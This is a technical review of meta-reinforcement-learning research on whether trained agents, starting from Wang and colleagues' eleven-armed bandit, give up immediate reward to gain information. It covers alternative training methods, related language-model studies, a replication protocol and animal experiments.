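If the safe arm gave a reward of 4, a network would have to read the clue almost perfectly for the informative arm to be worth pulling. Even if it returned to the safe arm whenever it failed to identify the target, it would need an accuracy of 0.86. A network that chose the safe arm in this version might never have learned the code, so its choice would be weak evidence of how it weighs reward against information.

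Starting with a low safe payout and raising it in stages would let the network learn the code while a few clues are enough. Norman and Clune expect, but did not test, that a similar curriculum would help their own method, because an agent that has learned basic exploitation can then learn basic exploration, and so on.

### Training exploration and exploitation separately

First-Explore avoids this problem by training two policies, which share one transformer and differ only in their output layers. In the bandit, the explore policy makes a pull, and then the exploit policy makes one using everything the explore policy has seen. Training reinforces the exploit policy when its reward equals or beats the best exploit reward so far in the episode. It reinforces the explore policy when the exploit pull that follows sets a new best. The explore policy's own reward isn't counted, so exploration no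 longer registers as a loss when the exploit policy is unskilled.

After training, the researchers combine the policies by exploring for the first $k$ pulls and exploiting for the rest of the episode. They try different values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest average total reward. In the safe-arm bandit, the average reward per pull stayed close to zero at first, then rose sharply to almost the best possible level after about ten pulls.

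In the 2016 task this procedure should find the best strategy. The explore policy would learn to pull the informative arm, the exploit policy would learn the code, and the search would choose $k = 1$, for a total of 20.55. But the search over $k$, rather than a trained network, would determine whether the information is worth the lost reward, and it would do so after training and for all episodes at once. If two arms gave the same clue but one gave much less reward, the explore policy's training would not favor the arm with the higher reward.

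Norman and Clune point out other drawbacks. The explore policy gets credit only for improving the next exploit pull, so it doesn't learn to take steps that only improve later exploration. It would have trouble with a chain of informative arms in which the first reveals only the position of the second. They suggest giving it credit for a weighted sum of all later exploit rewards. The explore policy could also be dangerous outside a simulation because it ignores penalties while exploring. Their example is a kitchen robot that tries out a recipe and damages the kitchen or hurts someone. They don't claim that the method trains efficiently.

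A simpler approach is to keep one policy and leave the rewards of its exploratory phase out of training, as E-RL² does. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that when a language model makes several attempts at a problem, adding up the rewards of all attempts can lead to greedy behaviour, and it proposes counting only the final attempt's reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), which trains language models to search for information over repeated attempts, includes a similar option and finds it helpful on ASearcher, a task that requires several rounds of searching.

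Leaving out these rewards removes the penalty for gathering information during training, so the agent can't learn when information is worth less than the reward it gives up. Someone also has to set the length of the free phase in advance. The map experiment showed that the agent may still fail to connect an early clue with a much later reward.

### Rewarding the agent for information

DREAM rewards its explore policy for each gain in information about the problem and subtracts a small amount for every step. Its exploit policy trains separately, with an encoding of the problem's label as an input, so it can learn before the explore policy explores well. A penalty on the encoding removes details that the exploit policy doesn't need. Without this penalty, the agent in the grid world also rode buses that didn't help it reach any goal.

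Liu and colleagues prove that their separate objectives lead to the highest possible return after exploration, given enough training data, flexible enough networks and an exploration phase long enough to reveal everything relevant. This guarantee doesn't count the rewards lost while exploring. If the informative arm of the 2016 task gave a reward of around −20, an agent trained only to gather information would still choose it first, although it would get more reward by searching the other arms.

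The labels are easy to provide when there are only ten possible targets. Liu and colleagues found that DREAM did as well on the map task when they randomly gave each problem three different labels. Norman and Clune object that a label is useless for a problem the agent has never seen, so the method can't be used when every training problem is unique. Every problem in their own bandit is unique because its average payouts are continuous.

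*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures information by comparing two predictors. Both predict the next observation and reward from the agent's history, but one is also given the task's identity. The explore policy is rewarded with the difference between their errors, plus a share of the ordinary reward. Pure noise is equally hard for both to predict, so it adds almost nothing to the exploration reward. In a noisy region of one test environment, the informed predictor's error averaged 1.312, while the exploration reward averaged −0.006.

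In practice, Zhang and colleagues use squared errors. In the 2016 task, this would cause the same problem as the variance shortcut for information-directed sampling. The exploration reward would favour a candidate, as would the share of ordinary reward. If the rewards were one-hot encoded instead, the uninformed predictor's expected error on the first pull would be 0.18 for a candidate and 0.9 for the informative arm, so the reward for information would favour the informative arm.

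Russo and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their work on "magic" arms. They train a separate inference network on the correct answers. A policy chooses the pulls, and its reward depends on the network's confidence in its final answer. The network learns from every informative pull, even an accidental one. Like DREAM, this method requires the experimenter to know the answer during training.

A different measure of information may not solve the problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct one simple environment in which agents can explore poorly while maximizing several common exploration rewards, including rewards for rarely visited states, prediction error and information gain. For each of these rewards, another policy gathers experience that is a better substitute for what the agent would have seen by acting differently.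 They also give conditions under which the existing rewards work, and construct an objective that always ranks strictly better exploration higher.

All these rewards have a drawback in an experiment on giving up reward for information. If training rewards the agent directly for information, its choice of the informative arm is no longer evidence that it learned the arm's value from later rewards.

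### Evidence from language models

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent confirmation of the trap in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They trained language models to ask questions before answering and rewarded them based on the outcome. In one task, the model questioned a simulated patient and then chose among possible answers to a medical question. Rewards rose during training, but the questions did not become more informative.

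To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the model's questions fixed and replaced its method of updating beliefs with a stronger one. Informative questions were then much more closely linked to high rewards. The model had used the answers poorly, which hid the value of its good questions. This corresponds to the first two steps of the trap.

They also replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown". This lowered the score from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning and from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. The trained model scored higher but depended less on the replies, and it was more likely to stick to its first judgment. As in the bandit of Liu and colleagues, the trap appeared even though gathering information did not directly reduce the reward.

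Their remedy uses simple signals of whether a step was useful, such as whether a question drew out new evidence, to shift credit towards the useful steps of an attempt and away from the others. The reward for the outcome stays the same. Across nine tasks, the method improved final performance by up to 60 points. The experimenter has to supply the signals, but the method tolerated some noise in them.

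Other work finds that reward alone is enough to produce exploration. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) argues that training across several attempts at a task encourages a model to explore first and exploit later. Rentschler and Roberts likewise conclude that exploration can emerge without a separate incentive. RL-squared also explored well in Norman and Clune's experiments when the safe arm gave a reward of 0. The disagreement is about tasks where exploring sacrifices immediate reward, and Rentschler and Roberts's bandits had no safe arm to create that tradeoff.

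Rentschler and Roberts's agent also could not fall into the trap in the usual way, because it trained on random play, so a low estimate for an arm did not make that arm rarer in the data. Random data could therefore remedy the problem in the 2016 task, where about one in 121 random pairs of pulls is the informative arm followed by the target. That is frequent enough to learn from. Useful examples would be far rarer in tasks that require a long sequence of correct actions, and the proof by Liu and colleagues shows how slow learning from random play can become.

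An agent trained to imitate a good strategy does not have to discover it. Chen and colleagues gave language models a reward of 1 whenever they chose the same arm as UCB, so training did not have to trace later rewards back to earlier pulls. The trained models often earned more than UCB, but they did so by exploring less, and they were more likely than untrained models to abandon the best arm early. UCB would be the wrong strategy to imitate in the 2016 task because it cannot use the clue. Information-directed sampling would be suitable, though an agent trained to copy it would not have had to discover that the clue was worth getting.

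## Repeating the result: replications, code and related tests

Wang and colleagues do not say how many networks they trained on the eleven-armed task, so their paper does not show how often training succeeds. Other researchers could find out by repeating the experiment. A direct replication, which trains an LSTM with advantage actor-critic on the same eleven arms, tests whether the result is reliable. Using a different network or training algorithm on the same task tests whether the result depends on DeepMind's method. A related test uses a different task in which the agent must still accept a lower reward to learn about its other options.

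Two web searches and one arXiv search for the eleven-armed task and its code found no direct replication and no run of the task with another method. The searches were too short to rule out either, and they did not cover theses, papers that call such an arm a "revealing" action, or tests of language models from 2025 and 2026.

### Code written after the 2016 paper

Several programmers have reimplemented the method. *Learning Policies For Learning Policies* (Juliani, 2017) described an implementation two months after the DeepMind paper, which it follows. Juliani trained agents on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities add up to one, on a "rainbow" bandit in which the reward follows a colour, and on a small grid world. The code's description, *Meta-RL*, also lists independent bandits and restless bandits, whose reward probabilities change during the episode.

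In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with A3C*, a copy of the bandit program, every bandit has two arms and every reward is 1 or 0, so the eleven-armed task is not included.

Other programmers have built on this code, and Ecosyste.ms' *Meta-RL* entry lists 109 forks. Trazzi and Hamdani adapted it in *two step task* to another experiment from the 2016 paper, in which a first choice leads with some probability to one of two states with different rewards. A later repository, *meta_rl* (mtrazzi, 2019), adds a connection to DeepMind's three-dimensional test environment.

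Lange's *'Minimal' Actor-Critic Pipeline for Memory-Based Meta-Learning* trains an LSTM on bandits that pay 1 or 0, and a Neuromatch tutorial uses a two-armed bandit. lucaslingle's *pytorch_rl2* reimplements RL-squared with a choice of recurrent networks and transformers, which would be convenient for running the eleven-armed bandit with other networks.

None of these descriptions mentions an arm that gives less reward than the others and reveals which of them is best. The code is not itself a replication, though it makes a direct one easier.

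### Adapting the code to eleven arms

Parts of Juliani's program need changing, but it already matches several of the published settings for the eleven-armed task: one LSTM with 48 units, a single copy of the agent, a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.8.

| Part of the program | *Meta Reinforcement Learning with A3C* | Eleven-armed task |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | 2 | 11 |
| Pulls per episode | 100 | 5 |
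| Last reward | A single number | One input for each possible reward |
| Weight of the entropy term | 0.05 throughout | Lowered from 1.0 to 0 |
| Weight of the squared value error | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The entropy weight probably matters most, because a fixed weight of 0.05 may end the early pulls of the informative arm too soon. If an experimenter changes only the bandit and training fails, they have tested Juliani's settings, not those of Wang and colleagues.

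The program also numbers the pulls inconsistently, from 0 to 99 while the agent plays and from 1 to 100 when it updates the weights. This is mostly harmless in a long episode, but in a five-pull episode, the update for the first pull would use the step number that the network receives on the second pull during play. The best first pull in the eleven-armed task differs from all the later ones, so the numbering should be corrected before any run is used as a result.

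Anyone who stops a run because its reward has stayed flat may record a failure shortly before the network would have succeeded. In Juliani's rainbow bandit, one of two colours pays 1 for the whole episode and the other pays 0, while the colours keep changing places. The agent trained for hours with no visible progress, then went from random to nearly perfect play within about 5,000 episodes. Learning what the informative arm's payouts mean could produce a similar jump, because the arm becomes worth pulling only when the network can decode enough of them.

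### Related tests that omit the cost or the information

A related test needs an action that gives the agent information about its other options but lowers the reward counted in training. Several experiments come close, but each lacks one of these features.

| Experiment | Information about other options | Immediate reward given up in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, eleven arms | Yes | 0.85 on average |
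| Russo and colleagues, "magic" arms | Yes | None, because training counts pulls instead of rewards |
| Liu and colleagues, revealing action | Yes | None, because the first reward does not count |
| Zou and colleagues, questions to a patient | Yes | None, because questions do not reduce the reward |
| *Learning to Learn* (2017), linked arms | Yes | None on the first pull, because all arms look equally good |
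| Norman and Clune, safe arm | No, each unknown arm reveals only its own payout | 0.5 on average |

*Learning to Learn* is the least demanding of these. Its bandits have two, four or six arms whose chances of winning add up to one, so a loss on one arm makes the others look better. The researchers trained on 1,000 bandits, tested on 100 new ones and repeated the experiment ten times. Their method earned more than its competitors for every number of pulls allowed. Before the first pull, however, each arm of a six-armed bandit has the same expected chance of winning, one in six. The agent learns about all the arms from any pull, so it never has to choose an arm it expects to be worse.

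None of the language-model experiments discussed so far requires the model to give up reward for information about other options. The eleven-armed task would be easy to write out as text, but what it tested would depend on the prompt. If the prompt states the rules, the model can calculate that the informative arm is worth pulling. This tests whether it can reason from known payoffs, as information-directed sampling does. To repeat the 2016 experiment, the experimenter would have to leave out the rules and let the model learn them from the rewards of many episodes, either by training its weights or by keeping a record of earlier bandits in the prompt. The 2016 paper might also be in the model's training data, so the experimenter should change the payouts, the code and the position of the informative arm.

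### Did DeepMind's AdA refuse to pay for information?

Norman and Clune mention a much larger system, AdA (Adaptive Agent), that may also avoid giving up immediate reward for information. AdA learns to solve unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It uses the same general approach as the 2016 networks, with a transformer in place of the LSTM. According to Norman and Clune, AdA's developers noted that it always maximized its return on the current attempt rather than its total over all attempts.

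AdA's developers make a weaker claim. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) gave AdA several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory and receives the number of remaining attempts as an input. On 1,000 new tasks, the researchers compared AdA's first-attempt scores when it had only one attempt with its first-attempt scores when it had eight. If AdA gave up reward early to learn something useful for later, it should have scored lower on the first of eight, but the two sets of scores overlapped almost perfectly.

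The equal scores show that AdA did not use the number of attempts in a way that changed its score. With one attempt, AdA probably gave up little or no reward to explore, because another result in the paper shows that it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. It is therefore unlikely that the scores were equal because AdA gave up the same amount of reward to explore in both cases, even when no later attempt could benefit.

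Bauer and colleagues leave open whether this is the best policy for their tasks or a limitation of their training. In many of the tasks, the agent may never need to sacrifice reward for information. One task, called "Two doors", has no equivalent of the informative arm. The goal object is behind one of two large objects, and the agent has time to check only one per attempt. Checking a door is how the agent learns where the goal is and also its only way to get a reward, much like trying a candidate in the eleven-armed task.

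The training may also have discouraged the agent from giving up reward to gain information, as the researchers acknowledge. They counted the rewards from every attempt and discounted later rewards. An attempt lasts 75 to 300 steps, so with a discount factor of, say, 0.99, a reward one attempt later would keep between 47% and 5% of its value. They also trained AdA on one to six attempts, so the comparison with eight attempts went beyond its training. Comparing one attempt with six would have avoided this.

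AdA is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The researchers describe a relevant test, in which an agent gives up an uncertain reward early to discover something that guarantees a reward later, but they did not build training tasks specifically to encourage this behavior.

### How often training succeeds

In their first bandit experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount factor and plotted the average of the best five. They chose these five on one set of 150 test episodes and plotted their results on another, so luck in the test episodes did not inflate the curve. But the average of the best five shows little about a typical run and can hide many failed ones. If each run had a one in ten chance of success, at least five out of 100 would still succeed about 98% of the time.

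This procedure probably did not apply in the same form to the eleven-armed task, because the paper lists a single learning rate and discount factor for that task but lists both as "tuned" for the first two experiments.

Wang and colleagues do give success rates for a harder task. In each episode, the agent sees two unfamiliar images, one of which always gives a reward and the other a penalty, so trying one image is enough to learn which to choose for the rest of the episode. With the best settings they found, 43% of seeds reached the highest level of performance when the network had two stacked LSTMs, compared with 26% when it had one. If each figure comes from 100 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point difference is about 4 to 30 percentage points, so the stacked network was probably more reliable.

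The paper's learning curve for this task averages the best 40 of 100 seeds. If the seeds were ranked by final performance, the stacked network's average would include only successful runs.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson found a similar success rate in their version of the image task, with 14 of 50 trained copies (28%) reaching maximal performance. The published learning curves average only those 14. In several other simulations, they trained eight copies with different seeds and plotted each one separately, so readers can see how much the runs vary. They also report making minor adjustments to the settings to get the networks to learn their tasks robustly. If a replication makes such adjustments, the runs used to choose them should not count towards its success rate.

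The image task is much harder than the eleven-armed bandit, because the agent has to process pictures and an episode can last thousands of steps. Its success rates therefore do not predict how often a network would learn to use the informative arm, but they show that a method can produce perfect play in some runs and fail in most. This can also happen in a simple task. In Norman and Clune's safe-arm bandit, four of five RL-squared networks never left the safe arm. AdA seems to have been more consistent. Bauer and colleagues report low variance between seeds and used a single seed when they compared versions of the system.

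### What a rerun of another bandit baseline found

In *On the reproducibility of gradient-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning baselines*, Deleu, Guiroy and Hosseini repeated a comparison on the independent-arm bandits from the RL-squared paper. They tested MAML, which learns starting weights that one step of ordinary training can adapt to a new bandit. A MAML agent therefore learns within a task by changing its weights, unlike the 2016 networks.

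MAML scored much higher in the rerun than Mishra and colleagues had reported. The table also includes SNAIL, the network they proposed.

| Pulls | Arms | MAML, Mishra and colleagues | MAML, rerun | SNAIL | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 67.1 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 70.1 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 500 | 5 | Not run | 416.8 | 408.1 | 405.8 |
| 500 | 10 | Not run | 448.0 | 432.4 | 437.8 |

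Mishra and colleagues had found that training MAML with 500 pulls took too much computation. Deleu and colleagues made it feasible by letting one worker collect many pulls in sequence. They also found that the code released with the original MAML paper uses a different training algorithm for the adaptation step than the paper describes, and they followed the code. Each of their scores is based on five seeds and 200 new bandits.

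The rerun's scores are suspiciously high, however. With 5 arms, the best arm wins five times in six on average, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would collect about 416.7 rewards in 500 pulls. MAML scored 416.8, which leaves no room for rewards lost while finding the best arm. A MAML agent makes one batch of pulls with its starting weights, adapts, then makes another batch. Its network has no memory, so it cannot improve during the first batch, and the reported totals almost certainly count only the second.

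If so, MAML could explore without lowering its score, while every exploratory pull counted against SNAIL and the Gittins index. The rerun still shows that results for a single method can differ greatly between research groups, but it does not show that MAML is better at balancing exploration and reward.

The same mistake would invalidate a repeat of the eleven-armed task, because the informative pull would then cost nothing.

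### A protocol for a direct replication

The eleven-armed task is small enough for a replication to be thorough:

1. Check the bandit with scripted players before training anything. Over the ten possible targets, a script that pulls the informative arm and then the target should average exactly 20.55. A script that searches the candidates should average about 11.0, and one that picks among all eleven arms at random about 6.6.
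2. Write down every setting in advance. Use the published values where they exist, and choose the missing ones: the number of training episodes, the schedule for lowering the entropy weight, the optimizer and the exact form of the value error. Tune them only on pilot seeds that will not count, and report how many combinations the pilot tried.
3. Train every seed for the full number of episodes. Do not stop runs that look stuck, restart them or replace them.
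4. Set the learning rate to zero and test each network equally often on all ten targets. Let it draw its arms at random from its own probabilities, as in training, and also record what happens when it always picks the most probable arm. In the second case, ten episodes are a complete test, because neither the payouts nor the choices vary.
5. Report three numbers for every seed: how often the first pull is the informative arm, how often the later pulls hit the target, and the average total reward.

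The number of training episodes and the entropy schedule should be chosen together. If the entropy weight falls to zero over 20,000 episodes, the network trains for a tenth as many episodes at each weight as it would if the weight fell over 200,000. To test whether longer training helps, an experimenter should therefore run separate experiments, each with its own full schedule, instead of extending the failed runs.

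All three numbers in the last step are necessary because different strategies can earn nearly the same total. The values in this table are calculated from the payoffs.

| What the network has learned | Informative arm on the first pull | Target on pulls two to five | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best strategy | 100% | 100% | 20.55 |
| The informative arm first, but only three of its ten clues | 100% | 37% | 10.5 |
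| A skilled search of the candidates | 0% | 35% | 11.0 |
| Random choice among the candidates | 0% | 10% | 7.0 |

A network that has learned three clues, and otherwise guesses a candidate and stays with it, is hard to distinguish from a skilled searcher by its total reward or its later pulls. The first pull distinguishes them, but it is not enough to show that a network uses the clues, since a network could always start with the informative arm and ignore the reward it gives.

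The experimenter also has to define success before training. One reasonable rule is that a network succeeds if, for each of the ten targets, it starts with the informative arm in at least 95% of episodes and then pulls the target at least 95% of the time. The rule applies to each target separately because an average over all ten could be high even if the network had missed one clue. When a network fails, the experimenter can tell from the three numbers whether it avoided the informative arm or used it badly.

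### How many seeds to run

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about how often training fails. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

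If all 20 runs succeeded, that would rule out the high failure rates seen in the image task, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven. If three runs failed, it could be as high as 34%.

Comparing two versions of the experiment takes more runs. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether training is more reliable when the reward is one-hot coded than when it is a single number. If the true success rates were 43% and 26%, as in the image task, they would need about 120 seeds for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 seeds each, they would expect about nine successes against five, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

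Training this many networks is feasible because each episode has only five pulls. Wang and colleagues trained each network for 20,000 episodes in their first bandit experiment. At that length, training 100 networks would take 10 million pulls in total, as many as the five networks in that experiment used.

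## Judging whether the agent pays for information

The network that Wang and colleagues trained behaves as an agent would if it accepted a known loss for information. Four premises have to hold for that description to be right:

1. The informative arm pays less on the first pull than the alternatives do.
2. The trained policy reflects this lower pay.
3. The network pulls the arm because of what the payout reveals.
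4. The network would make the same exchange in tasks it has not trained on.

The 2016 experiment establishes that the informative arm gives a lower reward. It partly supports the claims about the agent's policy and about why the agent pulls that arm, but it does not test the claim about new tasks.

### Does the network lose anything?

On the first pull, the informative arm gives an average reward of 0.55 and a candidate gives 1.4, so the network gives up immediate reward when it chooses the informative arm. One could still object that it gives up nothing over the whole episode. Training rewarded the discounted total for the episode, and by that measure the informative arm is worth 12.4 and searching is worth 6.8, so the network chooses the option that earned it the most.

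An agent pays for information when it accepts a loss on one pull for a larger gain on later pulls. If the later gain were smaller than the loss, the pull would be a mistake. The loss also counted during training, unlike in the bandits of Liu and colleagues and of Russo and colleagues.

The objection limits how strong a claim the result can support. The network gives up immediate reward, but this does not go against its training objective, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would seek information that didn't lead to reward.

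### Does the policy reflect the lower pay?

After the first pull, the trained network never goes back to the informative arm. An agent that had mistaken it for the best-paying arm would have stayed with it. But the network switches to the target arm, which pays 5, so its behaviour shows only that it ranks the informative arm below the target. It might still rank the informative arm above an ordinary candidate.

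The network's value estimate does not show whether the agent gives up reward for information either. The critic predicts the total discounted return for the rest of the episode, which is about 12.4 before the first pull, and this total does not separate out the 0.85 given up on that pull.

An experimenter could look for the missing ranking by blocking the target on the fifth pull and checking which remaining arm the network scores highest. By then there is nothing left to learn. An ordinary candidate gives a reward of 1, and the informative arm gives the same reward as before, between 0.1 and 1.0. If the network ranked the candidates higher for nearly every target, its policy would reflect the informative arm's lower reward. The opposite ranking would be weaker evidence, because a network late in training almost never pulls these arms and so gets little feedback on how it ranks them.

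### Does the network pull the arm for what it reveals?

The agent must use the informative arm's payout to choose its later pulls. The program picks a new target for each episode, so a network that ignored the payout would find the target on its second pull only one time in ten. Wang and colleagues report that their network went to the target deterministically.

The first pull is harder to interpret because the informative arm is always arm 11. At the start of every test episode, the network has a blank memory, the same inputs and frozen weights, so it produces the same probabilities for the eleven arms. Pulling arm 11 first is therefore a fixed habit that nothing in the episode could have changed.

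The informative arm gives a lower average reward than any other arm, so pulling it can only have raised the total reward if the agent used the result to choose later pulls. The usefulness of that information explains why training produced the habit of pulling the arm. The data do not show that the network computes the value of information during an episode, because they would look the same if it had stored an opening move and a list of responses.

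Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their two-step task. The agent chooses between two actions. One leads to state A 75% of the time and otherwise to state B, and the other has the reverse odds. In each episode, one of the states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to B, lands in A by chance and gets a reward. An agent that repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same action again, while an agent that plans ahead will switch to the action that usually leads to A. The network switched, which neuroscientists conventionally take as a sign of planning. But a system without planning can produce the same pattern if it has a suitable summary of the situation, and the researchers suspect that their network works this way. The same caution applies to the informative arm, where an even simpler mechanism would be enough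 to produce the behavior.

### The exchange between Shah and Gwern

A thread on the forum LessWrong discussed how much to read into results of this kind. The post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, describes an interview with Botvinick, the senior author of the 2016 paper, about his team's 2018 article. According to the post, a second learning algorithm emerges whenever a system has memory, has its weights trained by reinforcement learning, and is trained on a series of similar tasks. The thread's arguments also apply to the eleven-armed task, though it does not discuss that task.

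Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result follows from basic theory. In a bandit the agent cannot see which arm is best, so a good policy has to depend on what the agent has observed so far. Such a policy explores first and exploits later, and researchers should expect successful training to find it. Shah did not object to calling this a learned learning algorithm, but thought it was a mistake to treat the result as strong new evidence, particularly about the network's internal workings. Good behaviour in the training environment cannot show whether a network searches through options or has memorized what to do.

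Another commenter had suggested that the network might follow a very simple rule, such as usually picking the image that had recently given the highest reward. The writer Gwern replied that such a rule is suboptimal and would need only one neuron to keep track of the winner. Gwern cited several papers and summarized the researchers' case that the networks learn to approximate Bayesian inference, and that their memory comes to hold the summary of past results that an optimal player would need.

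Shah and Gwern can both be right. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the most in training, so successful training will produce behaviour that matches Bayesian inference, which should not surprise anyone who knows the theory. But Gwern's argument against a simple rule relies on the rule earning less than the Bayes-optimal policy, as it does in a noisy bandit. In the eleven-armed task, an agent can play perfectly by pulling arm 11 first, moving to the arm that the payout identifies, and staying there, so a stored list of responses earns exactly as much as full Bayesian inference.

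The 2016 result also keeps some value as evidence under Shah's argument. Anyone could have calculated the best policy from the payoffs, but not whether training would find it. Shah wrote in the same thread that reinforcement learning often fails, and that the optimal policy is only a first approximation to the policy that training produces. The networks that Norman and Clune trained, most of which always chose the safe arm, show how far off that approximation can be when exploring means giving up reward.

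### How close trained agents come to the Bayes-optimal policy

A paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, which Gwern cited, argues that fully trained networks of this kind act as Bayes-optimal agents and perform Bayesian updates internally. Mikulik and colleagues, including Ortega, tested both claims on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. Their bandit networks nearly matched the Gittins index and converged on almost the same behaviour in all ten training runs.

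Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' inner workings by treating each agent as a machine with states. Each new input moves the machine to another state, and the state and input together determine what it does. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be consistently translated into A's states so that both machines then follow matching paths and give the same outputs. The researchers trained small networks to find such translations in both directions.

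The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks simulated it less accurately, probably because they retain details that do not matter. An optimal predictor of coin flips ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A trained network may end up in two different states, in which case no single mapping from the predictor's state to the network's state is correct for both sequences.

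This is good evidence that networks can learn something close to Bayesian inference when the task requires it. However, the study used bandits with independent arms, and its conclusion holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges on it. With an informative arm, training may not converge on that policy even if the network can represent it.

Running the same comparison on the 2016 network would not show how it works. Mikulik and colleagues took the bandit histories for their comparison from the trained network's own play. In the eleven-armed task, a perfectly trained network produces only ten histories, one for each target, and a stored list of responses would match the Bayes-optimal agent on all ten. The experimenter would have to add histories that the network never produces on its own, such as a series of wrong guesses, after which a Bayesian agent has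 to remember which targets it has ruled out.

Finding the target's number in the network's memory would not show that the network has learned to use it either. Even untrained networks had memory states that translated well into those of the optimal agent in the bandit tasks. The researchers suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so the information is present before training.

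### Do animals pay for information?

Wang and colleagues write that humans and animals sacrifice immediate reward for information, and cite as an example Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*. In that experiment, two macaque monkeys chose between two coloured targets on a screen. A few seconds after each choice, the monkey received a large or a small amount of water. Choosing one colour produced a symbol that showed which amount was coming, and choosing the other produced a meaningless symbol.

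One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always. Both amounts of water were equally likely whichever colour the monkey picked, so it gave up no water for the information and could not use it to get more. The monkeys also preferred to learn the amount sooner when a second symbol would reveal it anyway. The experiment is evidence that monkeys like to know what is coming. It differs from the eleven-armed task, where an agent that pulls the informative arm loses reward at first but can use the information to earn more later.

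In other experiments, animals do lose reward by choosing information. The University of Rochester describes one in which monkeys choosing between gambles accepted about 25% less water if they could find out the result right away. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports a 2026 study, co-authored by Bromberg-Martin, in which mice also gave up reward for information that did not affect what they received. According to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, the mice were more likely to choose information the longer they had to wait for their drink.

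| Experiment | Immediate reward given up | Could the information raise later reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka | None | No |
| Monkeys, University of Rochester | About 25% of the water | No, it only revealed the result sooner |
| Mice, Thau | Some | No |
| Network, Wang and colleagues | 0.85 on average | Yes |

These animals gave up reward for information they could not use, while the network gained more reward from the information than it gave up to get it. The animal experiments therefore suggest another explanation to test in networks, that an agent may seek information for its own sake. Ordinary reward training gives a network no obvious reason to do this, but the 2016 data cannot rule it out because the informative arm was always worth pulling.

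### Would the network do the same in new tasks?

Wang and colleagues did not test their eleven-armed network on any other task. Their closest evidence on how networks perform outside their training task comes from bandits with two linked arms, whose chances of winning add up to one. They trained networks on an easy version (chances of 0.1 and 0.9), a medium version (0.25 and 0.75), a hard version (0.4 and 0.6) and one in which the chances could take any value, then froze each network's weights and tested it on all four versions.

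Networks trained on the easy or medium version did well when the chances of reward could take any value. On the hard version, they did about as well as networks trained on it, or slightly better. But training on any linked version made networks worse at bandits with independent arms, because they relied on a link that was gone. A network trained on the eleven-armed task would probably make the same kind of error and keep pulling arm 11 and using its code after the code stopped working. None of these transfers required the network to give up reward for information.

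Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, come closer to testing whether agents respond to both the reward they could gain by exploring and the reward they give up. They trained LSTM networks on a two-armed bandit in which one arm gives a fixed reward and the other an uncertain one, and varied the number of pulls and the amount of uncertainty. The networks learned to explore the uncertain arm under some conditions and to take the fixed arm without exploring under others. This split closely matched the choices of a Bayes-optimal agent that knew the number of pulls and the uncertainty. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) summarizes the result as showing that agents with short lifetimes (few pulls) should settle for small rewards that are easy to find, while agents with long lifetimes should explore.

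According to the review, studying each new condition also meant changing the environment and retraining. The results therefore show that training under different conditions produces different policies, but not that a single trained network changes its behavior when the number of pulls changes. Pulling the uncertain arm also reveals only that arm's payout, so the agent is trying a promising arm, as in Norman and Clune's bandit.

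### Three ways to run a test

Any change to the task can serve as three different tests, depending on what happens to the weights:

- **Freeze the original network and change the task.** This shows what the network has already learned. It is unfair if the network has no way of noticing the change.
- **Train a new network on the changed task.** This shows what training rewards. If a new network also stops pulling the arm when its payout is meaningless, the information was what made the pull worthwhile.
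- **Train a network on many versions of the task, freeze it, and test it on versions left out of training.** Only this can show that a network has learned a general rule for when information is worth its cost.

If an experimenter ends an episode after one pull without warning, the frozen 2016 network will pull arm 11, but so will a perfect Bayesian agent that expects five pulls. The result therefore doesn't show whether the network weighs the reward it gives up against the value of the information.

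A fairer way to put the frozen network in a situation with one pull left is for the experimenter to make the first few choices, always picking candidates that turn out not to be the target, and then let the network take over. The network can use the step number to track how far the episode has gone. The values in this table are calculated from the payoffs.

| Forced wrong guesses | Pulls left | Informative arm, then target | Search of the remaining candidates |
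|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15.55 | 8.44 |
| 2 | 3 | 10.55 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.55 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.67 |

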